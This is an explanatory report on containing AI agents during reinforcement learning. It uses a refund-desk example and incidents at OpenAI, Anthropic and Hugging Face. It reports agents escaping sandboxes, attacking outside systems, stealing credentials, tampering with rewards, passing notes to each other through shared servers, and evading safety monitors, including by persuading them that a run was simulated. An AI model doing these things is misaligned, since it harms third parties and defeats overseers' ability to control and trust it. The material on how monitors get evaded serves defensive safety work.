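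During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix and put them back only after repairs. The faults included reward exploits, broken tasks and misconfiguration, so an agent could exploit only some unknown part of that 10%. The share of episodes affected may also differ from the share of environments. The true number of faulty environments may be higher, since detection missed some and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag.

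### A model trained on 80 exploitable environments

To see what such faults can do, Anthropic trained a large model on 80 of its real environments that models had exploited in an earlier run or that reviewers had found a model could exploit. It then put the trained model into simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, with another language model producing the result of every tool call. The trained model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat.

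The checkpoint from which this training started made no unauthorised attacks in the same simulations, and none of the released models that Anthropic tested misbehaved to the same degree. The difference from the starting checkpoint must come from the added training, but that training included a large amount of practice at scoring highly on hard tasks as well as cheating. A better control would be a third model, trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments.

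Every environment in the experiment was exploitable, while in Anthropic's ordinary mix the flagged share was somewhat over 10%. Nobody knows whether the behaviour grows in proportion to the share of exploitable environments or appears past some threshold. The experiment also used simulated tools, and a model that suspects a simulation may act differently on real systems. The result could vary between models too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes two open models that learned exploits from examples and were then tested on 13 new kinds. Without any prompting to cheat, one exploited about 25% of the cases and the other fewer than 5%.

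Anthropic says only that flawed environments probably contributed to its own incidents. In a later assessment, which adds a fourth incident from January 2026, it attributes the incidents partly to recklessness and to reasoning biased towards carrying on. It had first considered them closer to operational failures. It found no single root cause in training. The biased reasoning appeared in training logs but didn't become more common as the runs went on, so the environments probably weren't rewarding it directly.

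Zvi Mowshowitz's *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes an earlier Anthropic experiment in which presenting reward exploits as acceptable during training removed the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still learned the exploits. This approach could make the model safer elsewhere, but it wouldn't save the refund desk any money, because the exploit itself pays out the refunds.

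### When a penalty teaches evasion

If the remaining exploits are penalised whenever a monitor catches them, training favours those that the monitor misses, which is the same problem as with an outbox's validator. Suppose that an exploit earns 1, the baseline is 0.6 and the penalty for being caught is 2. If the monitor catches the exploit 90% of the time, its average reward minus the baseline is 1 − 1.8 − 0.6 = −1.4, and training suppresses it. For a better-hidden version caught 10% of the time, the result is 1 − 0.2 − 0.6 = +0.2, and training reinforces it. Raising the penalty to 10 lowers the break-even catch rate from 20% to 4%, so training suppresses more exploits, but the ones it still reinforces are the best hidden.

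In the experiments with the test-overwriting model, models learned to evade highly accurate monitors by exploiting systematic flaws in them. Monitors that gave the model a stronger training signal suppressed more cheating, but models also evaded them more often. Better-designed monitors still sharply reduced cheating in two other settings, so evasion isn't a reason to give up on penalties. OpenAI's agents have already tried to deceive automatic graders by erasing or altering their logs, but none of the attempts to alter tool records that OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read.

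OpenAI plans to use more penalties of this kind, with reward models that discourage unsafe behaviour throughout reinforcement learning. Anthropic is more cautious. After the July incidents, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts during evaluations. It also made a version for training, modified to avoid rewarding agents for evading the classifier, but gives no details of the modification.

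Each way of scoring a flagged episode has a drawback. Lowering the score gives the agent an incentive to hide its exploits. Discarding the episode removes that incentive but repeats the problem Cursor found, because an agent that expects to fail would do better to trigger the monitor on purpose. The software could also block the action and grade the rest of the episode as usual. That teaches the agent less about the monitor, but a blocked exploit will normally still score lower than a successful one, so some incentive to hide remains.

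A monitor can fail without this pressure. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and the monitors missed the run in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package, because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

### Why a lower rate is not a limit

Training can make harmful actions much rarer. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic thinks revised training environments are part of the reason. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so it is hard to estimate from the 30% how often they would do so on real systems.

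Any such rate applies only to the model and situations in which it was measured. Training changes the model with every update, and the rise in probing at OpenAI happened within a single run, so a safe result at one checkpoint doesn't show that the next one is safe. Training also uses a limited set of tasks and tools, and an agent looking for an exploit tends to end up in situations that set doesn't include.

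The reductions measured so far are also much smaller than a long training run would require. A penalty as effective as the one in Li and Shi's experiment would cut Claude Mythos Preview's roughly 100 network breaches per million episodes to about 18. Keeping the chance of any breach below 1% over a million episodes would require cutting the rate by a factor of about 10,000.

A barrier outside the model can limit the damage whatever the agent has learned, as long as the barrier holds. If a further barrier stopped 999 of every 1,000 such episodes, the penalty would reduce the expected number getting through from 0.1 to 0.018 per million. This assumes that the agents that still try are no better at finding gaps than the ones that training discouraged, which is doubtful if the penalty selects for well-hidden exploits.

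## Testing containment before a run and stopping a run that breaks it

A developer can find many gaps in a barrier before training starts. Five checks cover the reset, the separation between episodes, the network, the tasks and the agent's skill at finding faults. Tests never find every gap, so the developer also has to notice a failure during training and stop the run quickly.

### Comparing the state before and after a reset

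The developer records the state of the environment, runs a test episode that changes as much as possible, resets the environment and records the state again. Any difference between the two records is something one episode can pass on to the next.

The record should include a fingerprint of every file, with its owner and permissions, as well as the installed packages, user accounts, running processes, scheduled jobs and clock setting. For the refund desk, it should also include every row of the ticket and payment tables, the next ticket number, the mailbox and the remaining e-mail allowance. The recording software should run outside the sandbox, because an agent with administrator rights could alter the output of a tool inside it.

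A third record, taken just before the reset, shows whether the method works. Suppose the test episode makes 40 known changes, and the third record shows 37 of them while the record taken after the reset shows none. The reset removed those 37 changes, but the other three are unaccounted for. Without the third record, the developer would see only the clean result after the reset.

Some differences are harmless, such as a new process number. The developer should list these one by one, since a broad exception, such as one for the temporary folder, would hide anything an agent left there. The test should also cover episodes that crash or time out. It should run at full load, because Amazon's abandoned sandboxes appeared only when thousands of requests arrived at once.

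### Planting a marker

The comparison covers only the places that the developer thought to record. To find others, the developer can have a test episode write a unique random string in each place it can, then have the next episode search everything it can read for those strings. On the refund desk, the first episode might put strings in a ticket note, a customer's name, an e-mail subject and an address requested from the package mirror. Because each place has its own string, the developer can tell which route a surviving string took.

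The search has to include file and folder names. The second message board on OpenAI's package server kept its messages outside file contents, so searching contents alone would have missed it.

The two episodes also have to share whatever might carry the marker. If a cluster assigns episodes at random to 160 machines, the next episode has a 1 in 160 chance of landing on the same machine. The developer would need 478 follow-up episodes for a 95% chance that at least one lands there, so it is easier to force both episodes onto one machine. The developer should also repeat the test with the two episodes running at the same time, since a reset at the end of an episode can't separate agents while they are both running.

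### Testing the network from outside

Next, a program inside the sandbox tries to reach destinations that the designer did not approve, such as public websites, internal systems and other sandboxes. A second program outside the sandbox records what arrives, because an error message inside the sandbox shows only that no reply came back. The request may still have gone out, and a single request can order a payment or leak a password.

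The test should include DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. According to OpenAI, the agent that reached a public chatbot on September 20 used a flaw in the DNS configuration. The developer should also test whether each approved service will fetch pages or forward requests for the agent, as the package server did.

Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block all internet access by default. The environment may connect only to the model, the keys for that connection must be stored elsewhere, and the organisation should verify these restrictions before every evaluation. After its own incidents, the company concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

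Retesting a newly closed route gives little assurance about other routes. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server on July 6, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents reached the public internet, and OpenAI traces that day's access to a different flaw in the same server.

### Confirming that every task has an honest solution

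Blocking the network can make a task impossible, so the check that the task can still be solved comes after the network test and uses the same restrictions. If the designer has a reference solution, software can apply it and confirm that it passes, as Amazon does. Otherwise, a model can attempt the task several times. Someone then has to read the log of a successful attempt, because its high score might come from an exploit.

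Repeated failures don't prove that a task is impossible. If 30 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10%. The designer can set such tasks aside until a person has solved them.

Tasks can also break after the run begins, for example when a target system goes offline. Repeating the check on a daily sample would catch some of these faults. A task whose success rate suddenly drops to zero should be removed from the run until someone has looked at it.

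### Having a model search for faults

Anthropic's guidance for outside testers describes a containment test in which the model reads the sandbox's configuration, looks for weaknesses, and then tries to escape. The model is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the test closely, and it runs without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox that would contain a successful escape. Anthropic recommends testing at length before an evaluation because the evaluation may involve thousands of runs. The same reasoning applies even more strongly to training runs, which are longer.

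The two sandboxes shouldn't share any service or login, because OpenAI's agents got out in July through a shared package server.

The model used to search for weaknesses in the containment should be at least as capable as the one in training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends attacking the sandboxes with checkpoints from frontier training runs, after a safety analysis, and testing every service that the model could touch. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes doing this continuously, with teams of its strongest models trying to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

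Developers should keep the logs of these tests out of ordinary training, because rewarding a successful escape would teach the model to escape.

### What a clean trial rules out

Suppose the environment passes every check, and the developer then runs n ordinary episodes without a containment failure. If each episode fails with probability p, the chance of a clean trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

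p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A failure rate below the bound would produce a clean trial more than 5% of the time, so a clean trial doesn't rule that rate out. The last column assumes each episode takes 460.8 seconds, the median in the Belayer measurements.

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound | Failures still possible in a million episodes | Sandbox time for the trial |
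|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 | 38 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 384 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 3,840 hours |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 384,000 hours |

The true rate may be far below the bound. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or roughly 1,580 per million after 3,000 episodes. After the developer repairs the fault, the count should restart from zero because the earlier episodes tested a different environment.

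### Why an agent that searches does worse than the bound

The bound applies only if the run resembles the trial. In ordinary episodes an agent mostly repeats ordinary actions, but it tries unusual ones when it can't finish its task.

Suppose the package mirror accepts 400 kinds of request and one of them has a flaw. Ordinary tasks use the same 20 kinds, none of them flawed, so the other 380 stay untested no matter how many ordinary episodes run cleanly. If 1,000 agents get stuck and each tries ten of those 380 at random, about 26 of them will find the flaw. If one of the 26 leaves a note where other agents can read it, those agents no longer have to search.

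Agents can also use one successful breach to gain more access within hours. During the attack on Hugging Face, the agents went from running code in one production worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters in under 13 hours. Agents in separate evaluations repeated methods that another agent had found first, so the attempts weren't independent, although the formula assumes they are.

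The trial should also give the agent the same instructions as the training run. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments after the attack, models were over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym when they had the software and standing instructions of a released product than when they had the sparser instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. A developer who ran the trial with the fuller instructions and the training with the sparse ones could therefore underestimate the failure rate a hundredfold. The time limit should match too, because OpenAI's agents probed their sandboxes more often when they could work for longer.

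Evaluations can also leave out a type of failure. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before letting staff use the model again.

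### What to watch during the run

Because tests leave many possible failures unchecked, the developer has to monitor the run itself. The following signals are useful on the refund desk because they fail in different ways.

| Signal | What should raise an alert | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| State differences | A new login, or a ticket that disappears | Data that an agent copies without changing anything |
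| Spending | A sudden rise in refunds per hour | Small losses spread over many episodes |
| Outbound traffic | An attempt to reach an undeclared address | Misuse of an approved service |
| Reasoning logs | A plan to refund everyone without checking | A plan that the agent doesn't write down |

The spending signal would have missed the 200 bad episodes. If half the tickets deserve a refund, refunds average $60 in an honest episode and $120 in a bad one. If 2% of episodes are bad, the overall average rises only to $61.20. The shop would have to compare individual refunds with its rules to find the bad episodes.

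Differences in system state can be much more obvious. On July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards. Comparing the existing accounts with a list of approved accounts could have exposed the unapproved ones during the run.

OpenAI monitors reasoning logs in several stages to limit the cost. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token, and larger models review the whole episode if anything looks suspicious. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is weak evidence about future incidents because OpenAI improved its searches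 with hindsight.

The Indian Express also lists two protections for the logs. Write-once storage stops anyone from editing them, and automatic graders don't see the model's reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its plans.

### The alert of June 27

An alert helps only if somebody acts on it. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let the package-server evaluation continue after responders had traced an alert about scanning inside the research network to ExploitGym. The responders had also found that ExploitGym's agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network.

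By June 29 the agents could run their own code on the server, but OpenAI did not take it offline until July 5, eight days after the alert. OpenAI's account does not explain the advice. One possible reason is that agents in a hacking evaluation are supposed to hack, so an attack on a nearby server can look like part of the test.

Pressure to finish may also have played a part. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report, describes e-mails in which two employees warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security reports seriously and acknowledged that it needs to move faster. The report does not connect the e-mails to the June 27 decision.

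In August, OpenAI made pausing the default. Its monitoring system aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and it pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would have required them to stop the run. The rule still depends on people following it, and OpenAI has been building software to end evaluations when nobody answers a page.

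### Damage as rate times delay

The expected number of harmful actions before a run stops is:

D = N · a · h · T

N is the number of agents, a is the number of outward actions each one takes per minute, h is the share of those actions that do harm, and T is the delay in minutes. If 1,000 agents each take one outward action a minute and one action in 10,000 does harm, together they take 0.1 harmful actions per minute.

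| Delay | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 0.06 |
| 30 minutes | 3 |
| 1 hour | 6 |
| 1 day | 144 |
| 8 days | 1,152 |

The delay includes the time to detect the harm, alert someone, reach a decision and carry it out. OpenAI's two 30-minute limits add up to an hour after the system detects the problem. Reaching a decision took almost all of the eight days that began on June 27. The harm may also grow faster than the table suggests, because h rises when agents share an exploit or training reinforces it.

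Shutting down a run can also be slow. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on July 20, 2026, and by July 23 staff reported that every workload using that family of models had shut down. On July 29 the company found and stopped one more checkpoint. It has since built a system called Control Room, which can stop a research workload from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works without each research team building its own off switch.

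Stopping the model's output may not stop everything the agent started. A script running in the sandbox can keep sending requests, and a login that the agent created elsewhere still works. A complete stop therefore has to end the sandbox's processes, close its network access and cancel the agent's logins. The developer can rehearse this before the run by ordering a stop during a trial and measuring, from outside the sandbox, how long requests keep leaving it.

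### Blocking an action before it runs

Blocking removes the delay for any action the software recognises. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a classifier for its evaluations that flags escape attempts and unexpected internet access. It blocks the flagged action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

If such a classifier caught 90% of the harmful actions in the example, 0.01 per minute would still get through, or 115 over eight days. Blocking reduces the rate of harmful actions, but the developer still needs another signal to find the ones the classifier missed.

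False alarms limit how strict the classifier can be. The 1,000 agents take 1.44 million outward actions a day, of which 144 are harmful. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 produces about 130 correct flags and 1,440 false ones a day. Only 8% of its flags are correct, and ending the task at every flag would interrupt more than 1,500 episodes a day. People who review mostly false alarms may start to dismiss real ones, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with faulty environments. A developer can reduce the burden by automatically blocking a few clearly defined actions, such as any connection to an undeclared address, and using the less certain flags to decide which logs people read.

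### Safety cases for training runs

Companies can also require a written safety case before a run begins. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggested that developers could use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development.

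On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge at each level of capability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's proposed procedure. The safety case for a run covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Another team member looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. OpenAI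 also wants a plan ready to pause every related run when someone finds a fault that could invalidate the case. By November the company reported that it had introduced safety cases.

In a safety case for the refund desk, the developer would have to state how many wrong refunds could go out before the run stops. The developer would support that number with the results of the reset and marker tests, the number of clean trial episodes and the measured time to stop. Connecting the agent to a new tool would invalidate some of this evidence, so the developer would have to repeat the tests.

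Published criticism has focused more on AI safety cases in general and on the independence of OpenAI's reviewers than on the September proposal. Six months before the proposal, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) wrote in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that researchers should rethink the foundations of safety cases for frontier AI. Their definition of a safety case concerns whether a system is safe to deploy in a given context. It is harder to apply to a training run, because the model changes with every update and evidence about earlier checkpoints goes out of date.

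The proposal is also narrow, since the Indian Express notes that it covers reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. The July attack came from evaluations, so a safety case limited to training might not have prevented it. By December 1, OpenAI was also proposing that all companies be required to show adequate safeguards before their models cross an agreed capability threshold, but it did not say how anyone would enforce this.

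The leaders with a veto work for the company that would lose from a delay, so outside checks matter. In November OpenAI gave four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, access to assess its models and safeguards alongside the safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. For example, Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

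## Cleaning up after an exploit has changed outside state

Once an exploit has got past the barriers, the developer has to repair the outside systems, the training records and the model. Cleaning up too early can destroy evidence, and resuming too early can repeat the damage, so the order of work matters:

1. Halt the run, because every further episode can change more and overwrite traces of earlier changes.
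2. Preserve the evidence before anyone deletes anything.
3. Revoke credentials, because an agent or script with a working login can undo the rest of the repair.
4. List what changed, both inside the organisation and outside it.
5. Restore or rebuild each changed system.
6. Tell the outsiders affected.
7. Use the list of changes to find the contaminated episodes.
8. Regrade the logs or roll back the model. The previous step shows which scores are wrong and which checkpoint is clean.
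9. Decide whether to resume.

The sixth step sometimes has to start before the fifth is finished. If someone outside is still at risk, for instance because an agent has their password, the developer should tell them as soon as it knows who they are.

### The first hours

Stopping a run can destroy evidence when training uses disposable sandboxes, because the software deletes each sandbox when its episode ends. Whoever stops the run should therefore also suspend automatic deletion, so that someone can save each running sandbox's files and memory before ending its processes.

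OpenAI's second response, on July 19, 2026, shows how delay can add to the cleanup. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from the service where OpenAI stored them. Some belonged to the company's own security monitoring tool. At ten minutes each, replacing all 956 would take about 159 hours. Evidence can also disappear while a run continues. At 17:11, containers and disks that agents had created were deleted, and the report's timeline doesn't identify who or what deleted them.

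Removing an account doesn't cancel everything an agent obtained. On July 9 agents had acquired access tokens for OpenAI's package server that stayed valid for a year. Responders have to delete accounts, cancel such tokens, and replace the keys that create new ones.

### OpenAI's two repairs

OpenAI repaired the package server twice in July. In the first repair, on July 5 and 6, responders preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials, removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the known weak points. But the leaders of the incident response didn't know about the message board, so they were missing an important part of the list of changes. Agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild.

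The second repair went much further.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July 19 | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| July 20, first hours | Ended six groups of containers that models had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts |
| Later on July 20 | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, wiped and reinstalled the machines known to be compromised, and began rebuilding the affected cluster, the database and the storage |
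| By July 23 | Locked down the weights (the stored parameters) of the research model's family and reported all its workloads shut down |
| July 25 | Stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| July 29 | Found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family |

The company also moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began replacing the associated keys.

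Preserved evidence helped connect the two companies' investigations. In files that OpenAI had saved from the agents' outside storage, responders found credentials belonging to Hugging Face and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already done so, and that OpenAI realised both companies were investigating the same intrusion. Hugging Face had also seen the address of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its own investigation. If responders had deleted the files without reading them, the companies might have taken longer to make the connection.

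Most of what is known about these repairs comes from OpenAI, which says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that worked with METR on the independent investigation, says the investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs or the earlier training incidents.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt

Hugging Face had to clean up without knowing who had attacked it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the flaws that had let agents run code, removed their access from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines. It replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also checked that nobody had altered its published software packages, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

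Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images. The agents had scattered code from their benchmark across its systems, and some of it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a machine. Staff couldn't always tell the benchmark code from real rootkits, so they rebuilt any system they doubted. Developers can do the same in a training environment. Replacing a service from a clean image that no agent has touched takes less judgment than inspecting every file.

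Working out what the agents had changed took longer. On July 16 Hugging Face was still assessing whether the attack had affected any customer data. According to a later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, the agents accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the benchmark. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the reconstruction's summary. Part of the evidence came from outside the company's systems, because staff fighting the intrusion retrieved some of the agents' logs from the container the agents were using as a base.

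Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data was taken. A developer's list of changes should therefore have a separate column for systems whose logs are missing or incomplete.

Hugging Face used language models to analyse the attack log in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator's request from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log inside the company. Developers who train agents should choose and test a model for this work before a run begins.

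### What Anthropic could do for three organisations

Anthropic had less to repair on its own side. It stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, 2026, the day its review began. Four days later, it notified the three organisations and offered to help those it could reach with remediation. It also sent the PyPI team information for recognising the malicious package.

Anthropic's message gave the two organisations it reached their first chance to replace the stolen credentials. Anthropic couldn't do this for them or restore their databases, because it had no authority over those systems. A developer shouldn't use a login stolen by an agent to clean up, even with good intentions, since that would be another unauthorised access.

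Anthropic may not be able to contact everyone the package reached. In its post, Anthropic doesn't say whether it identified the owners of the 14 systems, other than the security company's scanner, that ran the package.

A notice should include the times of access, the accounts and addresses the agent used, the files it read or changed, and the credentials it took, so that the recipient has enough to search with. eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M* explains that the affected company sees only the activity on its own systems, while the company running the agent holds the fuller record. Without that record, the affected company may have to replace credentials and rebuild machines before it knows what happened.

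### Why the repair has to come before more training

A model can use what another model left behind in earlier episodes, as one did at OpenAI on July 19 to regain administrator access. The developer therefore has to search for leftovers even if it plans to retire the model that made them.

A restored model can also learn the wrong lesson from damage that left behind nothing it can use. Suppose the refund desk's agent has been earning its reward by deleting tickets. The shop fixes the grader and returns to an older checkpoint but doesn't restore the deleted tickets. Customers still write about their earlier complaints, and the restored agent can't find them. Its scores now depend on how it copes with the missing tickets, so it may learn habits that suit incomplete records.

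### Following the effects to later episodes

The same deletions have already affected the scores of earlier honest episodes. To find those episodes, the software needs a record of what each episode read and wrote. Each entry should give the episode, system, item, time and result. Deletions count as writes. A search that finds nothing counts as a read, since the item may be missing because of an exploit.

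The search begins with the exploiting episodes, C₀, and repeats one step:

Cₖ₊₁ = Cₖ ∪ {j : episode j read something last changed by an episode in Cₖ}

The software adds to the list every episode that read an item last changed by an episode already on it. It repeats this for the new additions until it finds no more. Cordon records similar links within a single task, but here they cross from one episode to another.

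Suppose the refund desk runs 10,000 episodes in 100 batches of 100, all sharing one ticket database. In each episode the agent handles three tickets, and its score is the fraction it closes correctly. From batch 43 onwards, the agent exploits the reward in 200 episodes by deleting all three tickets. In 300 later episodes, an honest agent handles a customer who refers to a deleted ticket. The agent can't find that ticket, so it leaves the new one open and asks staff for help. In some of these episodes, it also writes on the customer's account that no earlier complaint exists. In another 25 episodes, the agent reads one of those notes and refuses a valid claim.

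| Episodes | What happened | Score under the corrected grader | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 exploiting | Deleted their tickets | 0, which is right | Keep the corrected score |
| 300 honest | Couldn't find a deleted ticket and asked for help | 2/3, but 1 on an intact desk | Run the task again on the repaired desk |
| 25 honest | Trusted a false note and refused a valid claim | 2/3, but 1 on an intact desk | Run the task again on the repaired desk |

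Regrading only the 200 exploiting episodes would leave 325 misleading scores, more than it corrected. The 25 are especially hard to find by reading logs because their logs contain no mention of a missing ticket.

These scores also push the update in the wrong direction. For example, a later batch might have four exploiting episodes, five honest episodes in which the agent couldn't find a ticket, and 91 unaffected episodes with perfect scores. After regrading, the average reward is 0.943, so each of the five honest episodes contributes 0.667 − 0.943 = −0.276. Training therefore makes the agent less likely to ask for help when a record is missing, even though asking was right. If the desk had been intact, the five would have scored 1 and contributed +0.04 each.

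Dropping the 325 episodes would be quicker than rerunning them, but it would remove mostly returning customers from the training data. Rerunning them takes about 42 hours of sandbox time at the median episode length in the Belayer measurements.

The list would be far too long if the software followed two kinds of link without limit. The first runs through the refund budget. Every refund reads its balance, so after one wrong payment the rule would mark all later episodes that pay a refund. The developer can narrow this by marking an episode only if the changed balance affected the result, for example by making a valid refund fail. The second runs through the model. An update that uses a bad score changes the parameters, and every later episode comes from the changed model. That doesn't make the later scores wrong, so the developer should trace the model separately.

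### Tracing updates and checkpoints

To clean up the model, the developer needs to know which episodes were used in each update and which checkpoints came after it. Suppose the shop saves a checkpoint after every tenth update. The first deletion was in batch 43, so the newest checkpoint that no exploit has influenced is the one saved after update 40. If staff first noticed the deletions around batch 75, they might return to the checkpoint after update 70, which would keep 28 updates, from 43 to 70, that may have used wrong scores.

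Going back to update 40 discards 60 updates. One deletion among 100 episodes changes the model very little, so a developer may reasonably prefer a later checkpoint if tests show no sign of the habit. But tests can miss the habit, just as monitors can miss exploits, and going back to update 40 doesn't depend on how good the tests are.

The record also has to include copies and descendants, such as models that continued training from an affected checkpoint or learned from its output. OpenAI found another checkpoint on July 29, six days after it believed every workload had stopped, which suggests that an organisation can easily miss one.

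The notes on OpenAI's package server show that even a harmless write can affect later episodes. When OpenAI reviewed its training logs, it found that agents had written notes into shared systems as memory or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and sometimes began to collaborate. By May 26, agents had reached the internet, partly by using information from the message board. OpenAI reports trends in unauthorised communication during training but doesn't say in how many episodes an agent read a note, or which updates used those episodes. A search that started only from harmful actions would have missed the notes written as memory.

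### When nobody logged the reads

If the logs don't show what each episode read, the developer can identify only the episodes that could have read the altered state. On the refund desk, those are all the honest episodes from the start of batch 43 until the halt, about 5,600. Rerunning them all would take 717 hours of sandbox time, compared with 42 hours for the 325 episodes.

Other records can shorten the list. The database may have its own query log, and network equipment may show which sandboxes contacted the database. The training log contains the text that each tool returned, so searching it for the numbers of deleted tickets, or for replies such as "ticket not found", would find many of the 300. Searching it for the text of the false notes would find many of the 25. Episodes that worked on a separate copy of the database can be removed from the list.

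For the rest, the developer can repair the desk, rerun a random sample of 100 tasks with the checkpoints that originally attempted them, and compare the scores. About six in 100 would be contaminated in this example. An agent won't behave identically twice, so the comparison can estimate how much the damage shifted the scores overall but can't identify the affected episodes. If the shift is too large to ignore, the safe choice is to discard all 5,600 episodes and return to the checkpoint from update 40.

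Exploiting episodes should never be discarded just because their logs are incomplete. Discarding them would repeat Cursor's mistake of letting an agent escape a bad score by breaking the evidence. An agent has no such control over contamination from someone else's exploit.

### Deciding whether to resume

Before resuming, the shop would need to check that the refund desk's tickets are back, that the corrected grader gives an honest agent full marks on the repaired desk, and that a search finds none of the accounts, files or notes on the list of changes. It would then repeat the reset and network tests, since the repair itself may have opened a new gap.

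After the July 20 repairs, OpenAI decided separately whether to resume each workload, with conditions on its environment, network, instructions, monitoring and review. ExploitGym stayed off, and lower-risk cyber evaluations didn't restart automatically. Two weeks earlier, evaluations had resumed within two days of the server going offline. Deciding separately takes longer, but it lets the developer restart an offline arithmetic task without restarting a hacking test.

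### What can't be repaired, and who pays

A developer can only partly repair a disclosure. Replacing a stolen password makes the stolen copy useless, so both companies did this early, but a private file can't be replaced. OpenAI preserved and removed the agents' public files at the outside storage company, but removing them doesn't delete any copies downloaded earlier. The developer's own logs may also contain the private data. Investigators need those logs, but the developer should restrict access to them and keep them out of later training so that a model doesn't learn their contents.

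Other people's lost time and decisions are harder to put right. Hugging Face's staff worked around the clock, and its users had to decide whether to replace their own tokens. Customers whose tickets the agent deleted have been waiting for answers that nobody was preparing. The shop can restore the tickets from a saved copy or find the complaints in its mailbox, then pay what it owes, but some customers will already have bought a replacement elsewhere. Giving all 600 customers a $10 credit as an apology would cost another $6,000. Tracing contamination also identifies the 25 customers whom an honest agent wrongly refused and whom a search for exploits would have missed.

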